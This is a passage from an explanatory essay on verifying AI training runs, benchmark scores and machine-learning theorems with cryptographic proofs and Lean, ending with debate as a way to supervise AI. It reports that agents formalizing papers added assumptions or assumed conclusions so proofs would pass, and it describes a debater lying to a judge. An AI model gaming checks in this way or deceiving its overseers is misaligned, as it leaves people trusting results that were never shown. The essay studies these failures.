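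As a result, the checking time barely depends on the model's width or the text's length, but it grows with the number of layers and the number of ways the plan divides the work. On one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory, TrainVerify took 8 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours for DeepSeek-V3 671B on 2,048 GPUs. A plan for Llama 3 8B took about 12 minutes. Lu and colleagues generated these plans themselves with a tool called nnScaler, so the results don't show that Meta's or DeepSeek's own training programs were correct. The DeepSeek plan only approximates the published setup.

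The team also recreated 14 real bugs in small plans for Llama 3 8B, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute. It found new bugs in nnScaler too. In one, a plan split a text among several GPUs but didn't split the table of word positions, so each GPU numbered its portion from the start of the text.

The trusted base is still large. The team wrote mathematical definitions of 40 operations by hand, which took 32 hours. nnScaler produces both the single-device version and the parallel one, so a mistake it makes in both could go unnoticed. The proof also assumes that the kernels and communication libraries carry out the plan correctly, and it doesn't cover errors in how they manage memory.

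Some plans deliberately depart from the definition. DeepSeek-V3 sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and real systems often restrict the choice to experts on nearby machines, which reduces communication but changes the result. TrainVerify can pass such a plan if the user tells it to ignore the restriction, but the proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one that will run. If the researchers' single-device code has the wrong sign in the loss, a correct plan will reproduce the error on all 8,192 GPUs.

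### Early records of training

A company could verify a training plan and then stop the run early, use other data or run something else. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and co-authors introduced in 2021, was an early attempt to detect this. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, and a verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals to check whether it produces roughly the same weights.

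Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues explain in *Verde* (2025) that the verifier chooses the intervals in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training mostly makes small changes. A related method checks whether each saved model has memorised the data it supposedly just trained on. Neither method has a rigorous guarantee. Fang and co-authors demonstrated practical attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), and Arun and colleagues consider such methods suitable only for low-value work.

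Some ways to cheat this design are easy to imagine. If the verifier examines only the largest changes, a cheater can keep the fabricated ones small. And if the verifier accepts weights that are only roughly the same, a forged record only has to fall within the tolerance.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography can remove the need for a tolerance. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A company that publishes a dataset's hash commits to that dataset without revealing it. A *zero-knowledge proof* certifies that hidden data satisfy a stated condition. Here, the condition is that the agreed training procedure, applied to the committed data and starting weights, yields the committed final weights.

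These proofs are built from additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Matrix multiplication fits this form easily, but ReLU's replacement of negative numbers with zero does not. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the trainer supply two extra values for each input z: its magnitude m, and a bit s that is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then describe ReLU in both directions:

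z = m · (2s − 1),  a = m · s,  g′ = g · s

Here a is the output, g is the gradient received during backpropagation and g′ is the gradient passed on. For z = −3, the trainer supplies m = 3 and s = 0, so both a and g′ must be 0. To test all three equations at once, the verifier picks a random number r, multiplies the error in the second equation by r and the error in the third by r², adds both to the error in the first, and checks that the total is zero. Wrong values are extremely unlikely to pass.

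Because the trainer commits to these values at every layer, the proof doesn't have to follow the order of training, and zkDL can combine many layers and steps into one proof. For an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images, producing the proof takes less than a second per training step.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that makes long training runs quick to verify. Each new proof covers the latest step and the validity of the previous proof, so the verifier needs to check only the last one. That proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run. But for an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16, Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove each step, so proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

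Verifying the training of larger models has been possible only in special cases. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviews the existing systems. One of them, VeriLoRA, works with models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes about 250 seconds per step, but it covers only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

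zkDL, Kaizen and VeriLoRA are all working systems. But as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, proof systems of this type require exact arithmetic, so they represent the model with a fixed number of digits after the point. GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, which round differently. A company that trains in the usual way would therefore end up with a proof about a slightly different computation from the one it ran.

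### Why honest runs disagree

When the data and code aren't secret, a verifier could repeat the run and compare the hashes of the final weights. But the hashes can't show how close the two sets of weights are, because a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the whole hash.

Such differences are common, because the order of additions affects rounding and varies with the hardware. One GPU might divide a sum of 4,096 products into 32 parts and another into 64, so they would round at different points. Even on the same GPU, the order can change between runs with the timing of the threads. Each small difference enters the weights and affects every later step, so two honest trainers can follow identical instructions and finish with different models.

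A tolerance would have to allow for all of this drift, and after thousands of steps it could be wide enough to hide a deliberate change, such as leaving out some of the data.

Arun and colleagues instead use a library called RepOps to make every GPU add in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …. RepOps lets threads work on different entries at the same time but adds the products within each entry one after another, which leaves some of the GPU idle. *Verde* reports the following slowdowns compared with ordinary PyTorch.

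| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama 3.1, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama 3.1, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA fine-tuning only) |

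The larger models generally do better because they give the GPU enough independent entries to work on. These figures are for 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. RepOps doesn't yet fix the order of additions across several GPUs, which any large training run would require.

### Two trainers and a referee

Once honest trainers get identical results, a client can hire two trainers and compare their answers. If the answers differ, the client can use Verde to identify which trainer is wrong without repeating the run. This works because two computations that start the same and end differently must first differ at some point.

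Suppose the run has 8,000 steps. Each trainer saves the weights every 400 steps and sends hashes of the 20 saved copies to a referee, who can be the client. If the trainers first disagree at the eleventh hash, the error lies between steps 4,000 and 4,400. Both repeat those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps that contain the disagreement and send a hash after each one, which identifies the exact step. Each trainer has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the run.

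The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation within the step. For each operation, the trainers provide hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first difference. If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the client's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to an earlier result that both had accepted. The referee needs to compute something only if they disagree about just the output, and then it computes only that one operation. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

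An honest trainer always wins such a dispute. But if both trainers dishonestly submit the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, and the client accepts the answer. The same could happen if both rent machines with the same fault from one data centre. The trainers and the referee also need access to the model and data, so the method doesn't suit a company that wants to keep them secret.

Arun and colleagues have implemented both the protocol and RepOps. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the A100, two trainers using RepOps would need about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. The team estimates that a cryptographic proof would require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run.

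### A proposal for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a company could prove facts about a frontier training run at an acceptable cost if an auditor checked a random sample of it. Nobody has built this design yet.

Before training, the company would publish hashes of its dataset, its initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, it would publish hashes of six arrays in every layer at every step. The company could in principle invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened, so the auditor would install a device that independently records hashes of the traffic between machines.

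After the company commits to its hashes, the auditor randomly picks a training step and some entries in that step's arrays. The company repeats the step from saved weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the chosen entries are correct. Unlike proofs from earlier systems, this one would reproduce the GPU's floating-point rounding exactly.

Sampling keeps the amount of work manageable but limits what the auditor can detect. With 4,605 random entries per array, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the entries is about 1 in 10²⁰. For an error that affects 0.1%, the chance is about 1 in 100. In the authors' example, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one array has about 33.5 million entries, so an auditor would have only a 0.014% chance of finding a single altered entry. The authors acknowledge that they have no proven guarantee for such small changes.

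A full proof of one training step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. The suggested audit of a 100,000-step run includes only ten full proofs, along with thousands of cheaper partial checks, for about $326,000 in total. If a company misbehaved in only one step, the full proofs would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering it.

The design works better for claims about a run as a whole. If a company promises to stay below a certain amount of computation, the auditor can count the training steps from the network traffic, and extra steps would be hard to hide. The paper's estimated cost for checking only this kind of limit is $15,000 to $25,000.

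They expect the scheme to add 2% to 10% to the company's training costs, mostly from making the arithmetic repeatable. In their test on Llama 7B with eight GPUs, this slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192. The proving costs are estimates based on assumed speeds.

The paper lists 13 open problems and expresses hope for a working prototype within about three years. The riskiest problem is backpropagation. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic for a model with even a million parameters. The design also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, or reinforcement learning after pre-training. The network device can't monitor traffic between GPUs in the same machine.

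A training run may not match its description even if the company is honest, because hardware occasionally flips a bit without reporting an error. The paper estimates that this would happen 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. An auditor would have to distinguish these accidents from deliberate changes disguised as accidents.

### Recomputing the score

The score is easier to check than the training, because running a finished model takes much less computation. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can repeat the test. For an exact match, the developer also has to specify the questions, the wording of the prompts, the random seed used to choose each word, the number format and the code that grades the answers. With hashes of all of these, a verifier can confirm that they have the right files, run the test and count the correct answers. If the model originally answered 731 of 1,000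 questions correctly, it should do so again.

Rounding can still cause small discrepancies. When two words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit may change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A verifier using a different GPU might count 729 correct answers even though nobody has cheated. Fixing the order of additions, as RepOps does, would avoid this but slow the test.

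If the weights are secret, the developer can provide a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce the stated answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe several such systems. One, zkLLM, can prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, so a test of 1,000 questions with one pass each could take up to about ten days to prove. These systems also use fixed-point arithmetic, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the difference acceptable when the model is only answering questions.

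The hash of the tested weights should match the last hash in the training record. Otherwise, a developer could document the training of one model and report the score of another.

A correct score can still be misleading if the model saw the test questions during training, because it will do just as well when someone repeats the test. An auditor with access to the committed training data can search all of it for the questions, but a random sample can easily miss them. If 100 out of a billion documents contain test questions, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including one. Repeating the test also can't show that it measures reasoning.

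### Whether the method helped

Suppose the researchers in the invented example trained five models with each method, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. They got these scores:

| Seed | Old method | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.8% | 71.0% | −0.8 |
| 2 | 70.4% | 73.1% | +2.7 |
| 3 | 72.5% | 70.6% | −1.9 |
| 4 | 71.1% | 71.9% | +0.8 |
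| 5 | 70.7% | 70.9% | +0.2 |
| Average | 71.3% | 71.5% | +0.2 |

The paper reported the two runs with seed 2. Every fact about those runs, from the parallel program to the final count of correct answers, could be true and have a flawless certificate. But across all five seeds, the average gain is 0.2 points with a standard error of about 0.6, so the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.6. If the true gain were 0.2 points, the researchers would need roughly 350 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

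Cryptographic records could at least make it harder to report only the favourable seed. The researchers would first commit to the code for both methods, and someone else would then choose the seeds at random. If the researchers chose the seeds themselves, they could try many in private and commit only to the ones that worked. With a record of all ten runs, readers would notice if the paper left any out.

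A reliable difference between the two sets of runs may still have a cause other than the method. For example, the researchers might have tuned the learning rate for the new method and left the old method with its default. A program can compare the two committed training descriptions and list every difference. But using the same learning rate for both isn't necessarily fair either, since it may suit one method better. Someone who knows the field has to decide what comparison is fair.

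The result may also not hold for larger models. Suppose that, over many seeds, the new method improves the score by an average of 2.0 points at 100 million parameters, 1.2 points at 300 million and 0.5 points at 1 billion. At 3 billion, the gain might disappear, become a loss, or level off at a small positive value. Certificates for all the smaller runs wouldn't show which of these would happen.

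Developers can rarely afford to compare two training methods directly at full size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a single run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Running each method with five seeds would therefore cost $600 million to $1.2 billion, so developers usually have to choose a method for their largest models by extrapolating from smaller ones.

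## Theorems about optimization and learning

A theorem, unlike an extrapolation from small training runs, covers every case that meets its conditions, including models too large to train twice. In optimization theory, researchers prove how quickly a procedure approaches the lowest value of a function. In learning theory, they prove how far a model's error on new data can differ from its error on the training data. Lean can check such proofs completely, but it can't determine whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper or whether the networks people train meet the theorem's conditions.

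### One guarantee in numbers

Gradient descent minimizes a function by repeatedly stepping in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Accelerated methods, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983, add momentum: each step starts from a point a little beyond the current one, in the direction of the previous step. FISTA, an accelerated method from 2009, has this guarantee after k steps with a fixed step size:

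F(xₖ) − F(x*) ≤ 2L · ‖x₀ − x*‖² / (k + 1)²

Here F is a convex function, x₀ is the starting point, x* is a point where F is lowest, and L limits how quickly the slope can change (F may also include a convex part with sharp corners, which L doesn't cover). If L = 1 and x₀ is at distance 1 from x*, then F is at most 2/100 = 0.02 above its minimum after 9 steps, and at most 2/10,000 = 0.0002 above it after 99. The textbook bound for gradient descent without momentum is L · ‖x₀ − x*‖² / 2k after k steps, which reaches 0.0002 only after 2,500 steps.

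The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The function x⁴/4 − x²/2 + x/10, which isn't convex either, shows what can go wrong. It has two dips, one near x = −1.05 with a value of about −0.352 and one near x = 0.95 with a value of about −0.153. An accelerated method that starts at x = 1 and takes small steps settles in the nearer dip and stays about 0.2 above the function's minimum, however long it runs. This example doesn't show that accelerated methods work badly on neural networks.

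The history of Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers in deep learning, shows how loosely practice can depend on convergence guarantees. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a convergence proof for convex problems. In 2018, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that the proof was wrong and that Adam fails on some very simple convex problems.

Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of the squared slopes, so a steep slope produces only a moderately larger step. Suppose x must lie between −1 and 1, and the slope cycles through 3, −1 and −1. The average slope is positive, so x = −1 is the best choice. If Adam uses no momentum and gives the latest squared slope 90% of the weight, the running average settles into a cycle of about 8.2, 1.7 and 1.1. In units of the basic step size, the slope of 3 moves x to the left by 3/√8.2, or about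 1.05, and the two slopes of −1 move it to the right by about 0.76 and 0.97. Over each cycle, x moves about 0.68 to the right, until it reaches 1, the worst point.

Few people would choose those settings, but Reddi and his co-authors showed that Adam can also fail to converge with its usual settings on other convex problems. Researchers kept using Adam because it trained their networks well. Checking the convergence proof in Lean in 2014 would have exposed the error years earlier, but it would not have changed the practical evidence for Adam.

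### From a PDF to a Lean project

Until recently, formalizing a whole paper took weeks of expert work. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *PAPER2LEAN* and tried it on 20 optimization papers, including Nesterov's 1983 paper and the one that introduced FISTA. All the agents in their main experiment used the language model GPT-5.6-Terra.

The system first converts the PDF to text. An agent then divides the text into items such as definitions, algorithms, lemmas and theorems, and records which other items each one depends on. The FISTA guarantee, for example, depends on a definition of the problem, a definition of the basic step and four lemmas.

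Another agent then writes each item as a Lean statement, initially without a proof. A checking agent compares the statement with the source and a repairing agent corrects any discrepancies, until the checker approves. Other agents then plan and write the proofs, starting with the items on which the rest depend. The system normally keeps the statements fixed while it works on the proofs. But if several attempts at a proof fail and the planning agent identifies a missing assumption, the system may add that assumption to the statement. Adding an assumption can correct a real omission, but it can also turn a hard theorem into an easier one.

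Much of the background mathematics was missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, so the team first prepared a supporting library of about 48,000 lines. All 20 projects then compiled with complete proofs. Together they contain 494 Lean files and 110,910 lines of code.

Token use ranged from 11 million for a 9-page paper to 275 million for a 30-page one. The total was about 2.2 billion, or more than 5 million per printed page, not counting a final stage that shortens the proofs. On three papers, the team measured the two main stages separately, and the statements took about a fifth of the tokens. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved the same 81 statements from those papers but used 3.4 times as many tokens.

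### What the expert audit found

Four optimization experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, with two experts reading each paper. They judged 473 of 494 items faithful (95.7%) and 21 unfaithful. The figures for individual papers instead add up to 24 unfaithful items out of 497. Lean had accepted a complete proof of every unfaithful statement.

Only seven of the 20 projects had any statements that differed from the paper. In the worst case, a quarter of the statements differed.

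One unfaithful statement came from a remark that the path followed by the paper's method converges strongly if a function has the Kadec–Klee property. The checking agent approved the generated Lean theorem, even though it doesn't mention the path and assumes the same property it concludes. Its entire proof is the command `id`, which returns the assumption unchanged.

Added assumptions are harder to judge. A 2003 paper by Moudafi and Oliny has a theorem that a momentum method converges to a solution. The printed theorem doesn't assume that a solution exists or that the distance between successive points shrinks to zero. The system added both assumptions, and Bai and colleagues consider this acceptable because the original proof already used them. The result is still weaker than the printed theorem. Bai and colleagues don't claim that the other conditions force the distance to shrink, and a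 user can't easily confirm in advance that it will.

The experts rejected a generated change to a theorem from a 2023 paper by Adly and Attouch. The theorem concerns a point that moves downhill on a convex function but stops where the slope is too gentle to overcome friction. It states that the point's speed never increases and eventually falls faster than 1/t, where t is time. The original proof constructs the rule that sets the point's velocity, and derives both the rule's main properties and the fact that the speed tends to zero. The generated version assumes both, so its Lean proof is valid but skips much of the original proof.

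Both changes added assumptions, and both projects compiled. To tell the changes apart, a reviewer has to check whether the original proof assumes each added condition or derives it.

### Errors in published proofs

Formalization can also reveal that a paper is wrong. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used a system called Theo to formalize the main theorems of seven papers. Five came from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. One of these, by Pham, compares the costs of covering a family of sets with fractional weights and with whole sets.

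Theo reduced Pham's two main theorems to a single inequality but couldn't prove it. The published proof of the inequality uses an earlier lemma, and Theo found a counterexample to that lemma as stated. A computer check confirmed the counterexample, and experts verified the gap in the proof. Unlike in the case of Adam, nobody has shown that the theorems are false, and another proof may work. The Lean project accepts the inequality without proof, as an axiom, and proves everything else.

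At list prices, the tokens for Pham's paper would have cost $688. Costs for the seven papers ranged from $438 to $4,527, but the team used a monthly subscription and paid about $1,200 in total. These amounts cover only the main theorems and what they depend on.

There may be several ways to fix an error, and the choice depends on what the author wants to claim. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that prompts the author to approve any repair that would substantially change a main result. It also prompts the author to clarify any statement that has more than one plausible reading if the context doesn't settle which is meant.

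Its developers tested it on three of their own papers. In one, about the effects of a treatment in extreme events, five of the seven results didn't hold as printed. The paper has a formula for the average effect when a hidden noise variable is very large. The formula holds only if treated and untreated people with the same noise would respond to the treatment alike, but the printed assumptions don't guarantee this.

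In the system's counterexample, a coin flip decides who gets the treatment. For people who receive it, the response grows with the noise. For the others, the response they would have had if treated follows the same distribution overall, but is small when the noise is large. The formula relies on the treated group and gives an effect of 3/2, but the true average over both groups is 3/4. The developers kept the formula and added the missing condition and a few others.

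The developers chose the papers, and several of the errors had the same origin, so five out of seven isn't an estimate of how often published theorems fail. It also isn't comparable with the 95.7% that Bai and colleagues report. Their experts counted a Lean statement as faithful even if it restored an assumption missing from the printed theorem, as long as the source supported that assumption.

### Learning theory in Lean

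A simple result in learning theory concerns a choice among N predictors, using n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's training error is within

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

of its error on new data. For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. But a network with 10 million 32-bit weights can be any of 2 to the power of 320 million predictors. With a million training examples, the formula gives about 10.5, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem is equally true in both cases, and Lean would accept it equally readily.

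Sharper theorems use the fact that many of those predictors are almost the same. They replace the number of predictors with the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the whole set. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalizes much of the machinery for this approach in Lean, including Dudley's entropy integral, which combines the counts at different radii into one bound. It also formalizes a theorem that a quantity that depends on many normally distributed variables, without being too sensitive to any of them, is rarely far from its average.

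The project took about 500 hours of supervised work. People planned the proofs, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote most of the details. The resulting 30,000 lines of Lean have no missing proofs or added axioms. Zhang and colleagues had to supply several arguments that standard textbooks skip, such as how to extend a result from very smooth functions to more general ones.

Lean now has many of the field's basic tools, but the project applies them to linear regression and a variant that favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Other Lean projects cover parts of reinforcement learning theory and the convergence of standard optimization methods. This is useful groundwork, but it is far from a bound that a developer could use to predict how a language model will behave on new text.

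Theorems about algorithms can be harder to formalize than the facts behind them. One of Theo's seven papers, published in 2010, presents an algorithm for learning a mixture of two bell curves from data. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized the mathematical result behind the algorithm, taking three earlier theorems as axioms. They did not formalize the algorithm, which was the paper's main contribution. The formalized result is that the averages of x, x² and so on up to x⁶ determine the mixture. Two distinct mixtures must differ by at least ε⁶⁷ in one of these averages, where ε sets how distinct they have to be. If ε is 0.1, the guaranteed difference is 10⁻⁶⁷, far too small to detect in any real dataset.

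### Assumptions inside a checked theorem

Authors can also assume the statistical part of a theorem without adding axioms to their Lean project. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) did this openly in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They study AI agents that repeatedly revise their own code, and argue that safety auditors should track changes to the tools around a model as well as to the model itself.

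Their main result is simple arithmetic. If code quality runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.4, all future improvements can add up to at most 0.6, so no more than six rounds can each add 0.1. Lean checked this result. The team had also conjectured that choosing the best answer from several agents could exceed the highest quality any one of them could reach, but Lean found a counterexample during the work on the proofs.

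The paper also includes a theorem about how well a combination of agents would do on new tasks. It relies on a statistical bound that Schapire and co-authors proved in 1998. A full Lean proof would have required a large amount of supporting theory, so the Lean version assumes the bound and proves only that the conclusion follows from it.

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem uses, so a reader can easily find the inequality that Theo assumed in Pham's paper. A hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement, so it doesn't appear on that list. A search for axioms and missing proofs in the project by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues finds nothing, even though the project doesn't prove the statistical part of this theorem.

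In this case, the hypothesis is a published theorem, and the paper's main argument doesn't depend on it. The team's safety argument depends more on two other assumptions about actual agents: that new tools can extend what a fixed model can do, and that the model still sets an ultimate limit. The team proposes an experiment to test the first assumption but hasn't run it.

### Checks beyond compilation

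A Lean project can therefore compile and still prove less than its paper claims. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such problems in five sets of exercises for theorem-proving AI. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of these sets, with about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. They mechanically confirmed a defect in 398 cases, for instance by finding a counterexample to the theorem. A person has to judge the other warnings, and some problems appear in several versions, so these figures aren't error rates.

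| Defect | How it can arise | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing proof | The command `sorry` stands in for a proof, and Lean compiles the file with only a warning | Search the code and list the axioms, since Lean records `sorry` as one |
| Added axiom | Someone declares a needed result to be true | Compare the list of axioms with those that the project permits |
| Reliance on compiled code | The command `native_decide` accepts the result of a compiled program | List the axioms or forbid the command |
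| Contradictory assumptions | No object satisfies the theorem's conditions, so any conclusion follows | Try to derive a contradiction, and find an example that meets the conditions |
| Assumed conclusion | The theorem takes as given what it should prove | Read the hypotheses alongside the original proof |
| Statement changed during proving | An agent adds a condition or weakens the result to complete the proof | Compare the statement and its definitions with a saved copy |
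| Missing or altered content | The Lean version drops a case or uses the wrong definition | Ask someone who knows the field to compare it with the paper |

Some alterations come from Lean's arithmetic, which defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0 for natural numbers. A momentum method uses the previous point, xₖ₋₁, so at k = 0 Lean would use x₀ without reporting an error. The Lean version of Moudafi and Oliny's theorem avoids this by applying the formula only when k is at least 1.

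Contradictory assumptions can be just as easy to miss. An early formalization in CombiBench, one of the exercise sets, had conditions that nothing could satisfy, so a prover could complete the exercise without doing any of the intended mathematics.

A program can also test new definitions before anyone uses them. Theo tries to prove several well-known facts about each one. If a definition of "cover" doesn't satisfy the basic properties of covers, it is probably wrong. Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that the definition matches the one in the paper.

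A report that a proof has passed can be wrong if the surrounding software has a bug. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a proof-search command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such cases among the proofs that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had counted as correct.

### The case for Lean certificates

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, propose that machine-learning theorists publish Lean proofs alongside suitable results, mainly self-contained theorems about simplified models. Their own paper is an example.

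Furman and his co-authors study why gradient descent usually finds good solutions even though the loss of a neural network isn't convex. A complete explanation has to allow for exceptions. For instance, a network can represent the parity function, which gives 1 if the number of ones in its input is odd, but gradient descent can't learn parity functions efficiently in general. Earlier simplified models either couldn't represent such functions or took too much computation to evaluate. Furman and his co-authors use a tree tensor network, which combines its inputs through a tree of multiplications. It can represent these functions and is practical to evaluate.

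They prove that if the model can represent the target exactly, its loss has no bad local minimum among the settings that use the smallest possible weights for a given output. Something else must therefore make parity hard to learn. They suggest the cause is nearly flat regions of the loss, where a lower value is available but the gradient gives little indication of how to reach it.

They formalized this theorem and one other with the help of language models. A tool called Comparator then compared the proved theorems with separately written statements, including the definitions they use. It also rejected unauthorized axioms and reran the proofs through Lean's kernel. The researchers reviewed the two statements but didn't read the generated proofs line by line, which is reasonable if the kernel and Comparator are sound.

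The process revealed one omission in the written proof. When the target is zero for every input, one step would set some of the model's dimensions to zero, but the model's definition requires them to be positive. The authors added an argument for that case.

They argue that, besides catching errors, formalization lets theorists who share Lean definitions of a model compare their assumptions directly and build on one another's lemmas. In an earlier project, formalizing a theorem about what certain networks can express led to a simpler, more general proof and a library that others could use. Language models have also made formalization much cheaper, although the team didn't keep the records needed to calculate the cost of its own.

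The main practical limit is how much mathematics has already been formalized in Lean. Furman and colleagues chose their two theorems partly because the proofs could rely on Mathlib. They left out a corollary, that from any suboptimal parameter setting some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing, because it depends on areas of geometry that were beyond the project's scope to formalize. If journals or conferences expected certificates, theorists might favour results that are easy to formalize. Readers might also assume that a certificate for two theorems covers the whole paper. Furman and colleagues reduce that risk by marking the checked theorems in the margin.

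A certificate for a simplified model covers only what follows from the model's assumptions. To find out whether nearly flat regions are what slows the training of ordinary networks, researchers would have to take measurements during real training runs.

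## Theorems about supervising AI by debate

Several theorems in alignment research concern debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems, both trained to win, argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides the winner. Proponents hope that honesty is the better strategy, because an opponent can attack a specific false claim in a long argument, and the judge then has to settle only that point.

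The 2018 paper supported this idea with a theorem, but the theorem assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real model might be right and still lose because it lacks the computing power to refute a lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved a version in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power.

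### One disputed step

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors describe the task as a procedure, M, with T steps. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers, and others require a human judgement. They model these judgements as answers from an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. They define the correct answer to the whole task as the one M would reach if the oracle answered all of M's questions.

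Debater A claims that M outputs "yes", and debater B disputes this. If no question to the oracle is longer than l bits, there is a protocol in which the honest debater always wins, at these costs:

- honest debater's time: O(T log T)
- judge's time: O(l log T)
- human judgements: O(1)

O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of". The honest debater does little more than run M once, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of M. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power.

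Suppose the question is whether at least three of five studies are free of clear flaws. M asks for a judgement on each study, keeps a running total and compares the total with three. The true total is two, but A claims that the answer is yes and writes out every step:

| Study | What a person would say | A's entry | A's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Sound | 1 |
| 2 | Flawed | Flawed | 1 |
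| 3 | Sound | Sound | 2 |
| 4 | Flawed | Sound | 3 |
| 5 | Flawed | Flawed | 3 |

B works through the same steps, predicts what a person would say about each study, and points to A's entry for study 4. The judge reads that study, finds the flaw and declares B the winner. A could instead enter all five judgements correctly but wrongly give the total as 3. B would then point to that line, and the judge would only need to check the addition. If A's conclusion is false, at least one line must be wrong given the lines it depends on. If A is honest and B objects to a correct line, the judge confirms the line and A wins. With 5,000 studies, each debater would have to assess all of them, but the judge would still read at most one.

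Computer scientists already had protocols in which a single powerful prover convinces a weak verifier. But some of the central theorems behind them fail when the computation includes questions to a black box, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use two competing debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for this kind of computation, so the second debater may not always be necessary. The paper presents these protocols as an extension of earlier work on delegating computation.

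### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the paper's main theorem uses an oracle that answers yes with some probability. At each step, A states that probability, and the debaters draw a random number together to decide which answer to use. If B thinks A's probability is wrong, B stops the debate and the judge polls human raters. For example, A might say that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in a study about caffeine and learning. A wins if the poll result is close enough to three quarters.

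Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that for any other oracle O′,

|P(M outputs yes with O) − P(M outputs yes with O′)| < K · (largest gap between O and O′ on any question)

Suppose M asks 100 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If the chance of a yes on each question falls from 100% to 99%, the chance that M outputs yes falls from 100% to about 37%, so K must be more than 63. If M instead picks one of the 100 questions at random and returns its answer, K just above 1 is enough.

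If M would reach the right answer more than two thirds of the time, the theorem guarantees that the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this probability. The honest debater needs O(K² T log T) time and the judge needs O(K²) human judgements, so debate saves the judge work only if K is well below the square root of T. In the example where all 100 answers must be yes, K² is about 4,000 or more, so checking every step would be no more work for the judge.

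Even a fixed number of judgements can be very large. With K = 1, the paper's protocol requires about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. The proof leaves wide margins, and a tighter analysis would reduce that number, but the theorem as it stands doesn't give a number of ratings that people could practically provide.

### The Lean proof

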